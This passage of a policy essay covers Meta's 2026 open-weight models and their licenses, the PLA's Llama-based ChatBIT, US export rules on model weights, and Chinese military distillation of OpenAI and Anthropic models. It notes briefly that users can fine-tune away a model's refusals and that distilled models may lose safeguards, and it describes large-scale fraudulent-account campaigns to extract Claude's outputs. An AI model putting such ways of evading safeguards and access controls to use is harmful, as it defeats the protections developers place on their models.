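The argument over the military clause concerned the Llama models, which Meta was about to move away from. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year and the first from its Meta Superintelligence Labs division. Muse Spark was closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. People used it through Meta's own service. According to Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for developers, the service's terms apply to such models instead of an open-weights license. Meta can enforce those terms by closing accounts.

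Four months later, Meta returned to open weights with a smaller model and a much looser license. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model has 30 billion parameters, was distilled from the larger Muse, and was released on August 10, 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license.

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license. Users who pass the software on must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The license doesn't forbid any particular uses, including military ones. Baseten adds that use of Muse Glimmer is subject to "its terms and usage policy", but Hugging Face, which worked with Meta on software support for the launch, mentions only Apache 2.0. If Meta did attach a separate policy with a military ban, the ban would conflict with the license, which grants rights for any purpose.

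Under that license, a team like ChatBIT's could build a military chatbot on Muse Glimmer without breaching the terms, as long as it kept the required notices. Meta could no longer call the use unauthorized. Llama's terms allow Meta to terminate the license over military use, but it could not do so here because the copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable. In practice this changes little for a foreign army, but it does more for Lockheed Martin, which can now use the model without asking Meta.

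Muse Glimmer is also a far better starting point than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023. It can read documents, work with images and video, write code and operate other software. Hugging Face says the practical minimum for fine-tuning it with LoRA, the low-compute method that ChatBIT's developers seem to have used, is a single data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. In one demonstration, the model locates a bridge in a photograph. Software for finding objects in images had been freely available for years, so this ability adds little risk, but a small team can now get it in the same model as a capable chatbot.

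On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. It is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already offered through its own service (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind the best Chinese ones.

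With Muse Spark Open, Meta returned to setting its own license terms. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta calls them the "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms" and says they let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some must pay or ask permission. Meta does not say in the announcement whether the license forbids military use. If Meta has brought back that ban, American defense agencies will need an exception again.

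Meta said more about safety measures in the model itself. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be open, and tested it for the most severe risks under its own framework. The model met the framework's thresholds for release. Such tests can keep a dangerous model from being released, which a use policy cannot do. But they would be unlikely to stop another ChatBIT, because answering questions about foreign laboratories is far from a severe risk. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

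Very large open models used to need a commercial data center, so Meta had some hope that a takedown request to a hosting company would have an effect. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as ChatBIT's base model, yet Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. The weights would take up 1.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so the advertised setup must use a compressed version. Anyone who can buy the two machines can run the model in an office without a hosting company.

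Zuckerberg's reasons for open release had changed little since 2024. In his August 2026 essay, he called for removing hurdles to American open models. He presumably meant government rules, but a ban on military use in Meta's own license is also a hurdle, at least for American contractors. In October Meta added that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. It also held that open releases help safety research across the field. None of these is a reason to treat one army's use differently from another's.

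Meta does not extend this freedom to its best models. Muse Spark Open followed two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary. In July 2024, Zuckerberg had argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies would steal the weights. If security is now a reason to keep a model closed, Meta must think that closing it offers some protection, even if only against misuse by people who could not steal the weights.

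## Lessons drawn for open-weights policy and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

When ChatBIT was reported, Washington was already debating whether the government should restrict open-weight models, and both sides cited it. Supporters of restrictions pointed out that researchers working for the PLA had ignored Meta's terms. Opponents replied that an old 13-billion-parameter model had given China little it didn't already have. Both points were fair, but the two sides mainly disagreed about stronger future models and what a government could usefully do.

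### Proposals for more control

Cheung called the bans in Llama's license "paper tigers" because Meta cannot enforce them against the PLA. He attributed the problem to releasing technology on trust and asked for "balanced oversight" that would keep the benefits of open models while limiting their misuse. He didn't specify who should provide this oversight or at what stage. The stage matters because once a model is out, a government agency can't see how people use it any more than Meta can. A review before release could stop a model, but it probably would have let the first LLaMA through. The Chinese researchers in Cheung's survey complained that Llama lacked military knowledge and had been trained on too little Chinese text.

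Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the proposed ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. The bill would let the government put export controls on AI models. The Just Security article warned that it could effectively stop American developers from releasing open weights, while the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, described it as a bill about models that make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to develop. If the think tank was right, the bill would not have covered ChatBIT's base model, which was far too weak to be much help with such weapons.

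*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary by Annemarie Mugisa Acen for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that governments had neglected open models in their talks on military AI. Acen wanted them to develop shared rules through forums such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), set up early warning of suspicious military uses, and encourage states to be open about their own projects. She conceded that binding agreements would be hard to enforce.

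Early warning is the most practical of these ideas, although it would have to rely on what armies publish and buy, because the models send back no information about how they are used. Her examples of safeguards are weaker. One is Llama Guard, a separate Meta program that screens a model's answers for harmful content, but anyone running Llama on their own computers can leave it out. Another is BLOOM, an open model released with the same kind of use restrictions that ChatBIT's developers had ignored.

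### The marginal risk of ChatBIT

William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that studies security and new technology, told Reuters that he saw no way of keeping China "out of the cookie jar" because the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much (carried by Daily Maverick, 2024). This argument applies less well to weights than to knowledge, since a scientist can learn from a colleague how to train a large model and still lack the chips and money to do it. CSET later summarized his view more narrowly, as doubt that the United States could prevent such developments "entirely", and a policy that only delayed them could still be worth having.

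Others thought releasing LLaMA had added little marginal risk, in NTIA's sense, because China had good models of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation noted in November 2024 that DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese open model, already rivaled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most benchmarks. The Just Security article made the same point and called Llama 1 "ancient by AI standards".

These comparisons are slightly unfair to the critics, because they use the Chinese models of late 2024. Zhang and colleagues published their paper that June, so they must have picked their base model earlier, when the Chinese alternatives were weaker. But Baichuan and Alibaba had both released Chinese models of about the same size during 2023, with the advantage of more Chinese training text. Without LLaMA, the team could probably have built something similar with a few months' delay at most. ChatBIT's marginal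 risk was therefore small, even if a chatbot that answers military questions is of much use to an army.

The think tank wanted the government to close gaps in its controls on advanced chips, and companies to hold back models with dangerous abilities. It expected the chip controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese models, and thought that publishing a much stronger model would let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". It also wrote that the PLA had already deployed a Llama-derived model, but there is no good evidence of this. The Just Security article drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, arguing that Washington should help American open models compete because, if Chinese open models were as good, restrictions would hand the world market to China.

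### Wynn-Williams's "straight line"

In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), offered a different explanation of ChatBIT, blaming the company's dealings with Beijing. In written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, she said that the company began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on emerging technologies, including AI, in 2015. She said the explicit goal was to help China outcompete American companies, and that "there's a straight line you can draw" from those briefings to Chinese military models based on Llama. At the hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley said that the PLA had also received briefings (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*), an allegation that her written statement doesn't contain.

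Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower*. He said Zuckerberg had been public about wanting to offer Meta's services in China, and that the company does not operate them there today. The denial doesn't specifically address the AI briefings.

The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, wrote to Zuckerberg and asked him to testify under oath. In the letter, reproduced in *We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), he lists the briefings and the military use of Meta's AI in a single item but does not claim that the briefings led to the military use.

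Any briefing in 2015 may have had nothing to do with ChatBIT. Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in 2017, and Meta released the first LLaMA in 2023, so she was not there to see how the model was developed or released. The transformer, the design behind Llama and most other language models, was only introduced in 2017. A 2015 briefing could have covered AI in general, but not how to use a model released eight years later. ChatBIT's developers also did not need a briefing, because they could get the weights online and the fine-tuning methods from published papers.

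Her account of the briefings could still be true. She said she had documents, and a company that taught a foreign government how to compete with American firms would deserve an investigation whether or not that teaching contributed to ChatBIT. But to support a straight line from the briefings to the later military research, she would need evidence of a connection, such as a person or project that links them, and she gave none in her testimony. If the briefings had been the cause, Congress should look at companies' contacts with foreign officials, because restricting open weights would not address the problem.

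### What US export law covers

Export law did little to keep published models from China. The Export Administration Regulations, the main rules for civilian technology with military uses, do not apply to unclassified software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). A lawyer could question whether Llama meets that definition, because its license puts conditions on redistributing it. The first LLaMA fits even less well, since Meta chose who received it. In practice, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has not required licenses for exporting open weights.

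The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this practice in January 2025, when it introduced its first control on weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The bureau would presume against granting one, though it exempted many transfers to companies from 18 allies and partners if they took specified security measures. Open models were exempt whatever their size. A developer could therefore need a license to store its weights in a data center abroad but not to publish the same weights worldwide.

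The bureau explained that it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights, for example to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks "for now".

Even without that exemption, the rule would not have touched ChatBIT's base model. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that comes to

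6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations,

which is about 1,300 times below the threshold. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also have caught a very large number of ordinary models, including many made outside the United States.

Commerce had not finished rescinding the rule by May 2026, although it is often described as rescinded. Neither the rule's legal status nor its enforcement affects open weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined that announcement a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal the rule, which remained legally in effect. It also found that the decision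 not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that they might still face some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

The Trump administration also encouraged American developers to publish open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly because it saw strategic value in other countries adopting them. The plan did not change the export regulations. By then, at least in the White House, concern that the rest of the world would use Chinese models had replaced McCaul's concern about China using American ones.

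### Chinese open models

That worry was well founded. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reported that most Chinese labs publish their weights and have narrowed the gap with the best Western models. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face, where developers had made more than 100,000 versions of it. NTIA had argued in 2024 that open American models would discourage foreign developers from building on a competitor's, but many had evidently done so anyway. In October 2026 Lambert still ranked the best Chinese open models above Muse Spark Open, the strongest American one.

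Haver's 2025 study found that the PLA had also quickly adopted DeepSeek's models early that year, very likely for intelligence work, and that Chinese military developers had probably adapted Alibaba's models too. This fits the marginal-risk argument, since a Chinese officer has good reasons to prefer a domestic model, which handles Chinese better, has no foreign license and raises no suspicion of foreign tampering.

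The think tank's forecast that the gap would widen has held up less well, at least through March 2026. Chip controls may have slowed Chinese labs, and the labs may have made up the difference in other ways. Luong credits their open ecosystem with helping them innovate despite limited computing power. American officials point instead to distillation.

### The Reuters review of July 2026

Distillation, the method behind Vicuna, trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. It is common and often legitimate. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, so it costs much less to run, and its owner can keep it on a private network.

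*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), published by Reuters on July 31, 2026, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Cheung had analyzed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters added about two dozen military cases. The review found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of closed-weight models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

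The 80 papers are about distillation in general, and some of the examples in the story, such as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, mention no American teacher model. The total is therefore not a count of military uses of American models.

The first of two cases comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing, whose researchers wanted a model that could summarize software code. According to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, presumably not secret, and used those summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) adds that the researchers found no significant difference between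 the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision, which is an impressive result, though on one narrow task. Reuters describes the unit as working on military intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

In the other case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that sorts text. They proposed using the program to monitor social media and moderate content, which is closer to censorship than to combat.

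Anthropic replied that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms controlled by Beijing, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond. Anthropic described its policy accurately, as Meta had when asked about ChatBIT, but in both cases researchers got what they wanted despite the policy.

Anthropic had also made a much larger accusation against Alibaba that June. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleged operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard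 to spot. The allegation concerns a commercial developer rather than the PLA, but it becomes relevant to military use if PLA researchers build on the resulting models.

Cheung warned that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers mostly describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, and current practice may be more advanced. Like the ChatBIT paper, however, these published experiments do not prove that a working military system exists. Cheung judged the role of distillation in Chinese AI problematic but "not decisive". Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected abilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system but does not make its owner independent of the best models.

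### Restricting release or relying on closed models

The case for restricting American open weights to hold back the PLA is weaker than it was in 2024. If Meta had withheld Muse Spark Open, PLA researchers would still have had better Chinese models to download. Restrictions could matter again if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese one, or one with a dangerous ability that Chinese open models lacked. The Foundation for American Innovation had this situation in mind, and its argument still holds there. A general ban on releases would go much further than that argument requires.

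Even if Chinese models are good only because they learned from American ones, as some critics might argue, banning open weights would not have prevented this in the following examples, because the suspected teachers were closed models. There is some evidence for the critics' view. Cheung describes a test by a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These responses don't prove deliberate copying, because a model can pick up such statements from chatbot conversations posted online. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has denied the Trump administration's claim that it used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

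Keeping models closed gives less protection than its supporters hoped. The terms of service for closed models have much the same weakness as Llama's license. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, but Cheung cites a Chinese legal scholar who concluded that such clauses are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. The AI diffusion rule also left distillation possible, because it guarded closed weights against export and theft but put no new restrictions on using the models through an online service, which is all that distillation requires.

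Keeping a model closed still makes military use slower and narrower and gives the developer some chance of noticing it, which a license cannot do. Anthropic could count the suspicious accounts and shut them down, while Meta learned of ChatBIT from a journal. Because GPT-3.5 was closed, Unit 96941 had to go through an extra stage of training and ended up with a model that could do only one job. If GPT-3.5 had been open, the unit could have copied all of it onto a military network and altered it freely. How much keeping a model closed helps depends on what else the army can download, and by 2026 that included models far better than GPT-3.5.

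American policy in 2026 has accordingly turned toward distillation. On April 23 the White House's science office accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, both chambers of Congress were advancing bills on distillation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their defenses through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The analysis interprets the American response as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open models. Beijing rejects the accusations as "hegemonism" and says American firms do similar things. A 2026 article in Just Security argued that, beyond protecting companies from theft, the government has its own interest in keeping the extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.
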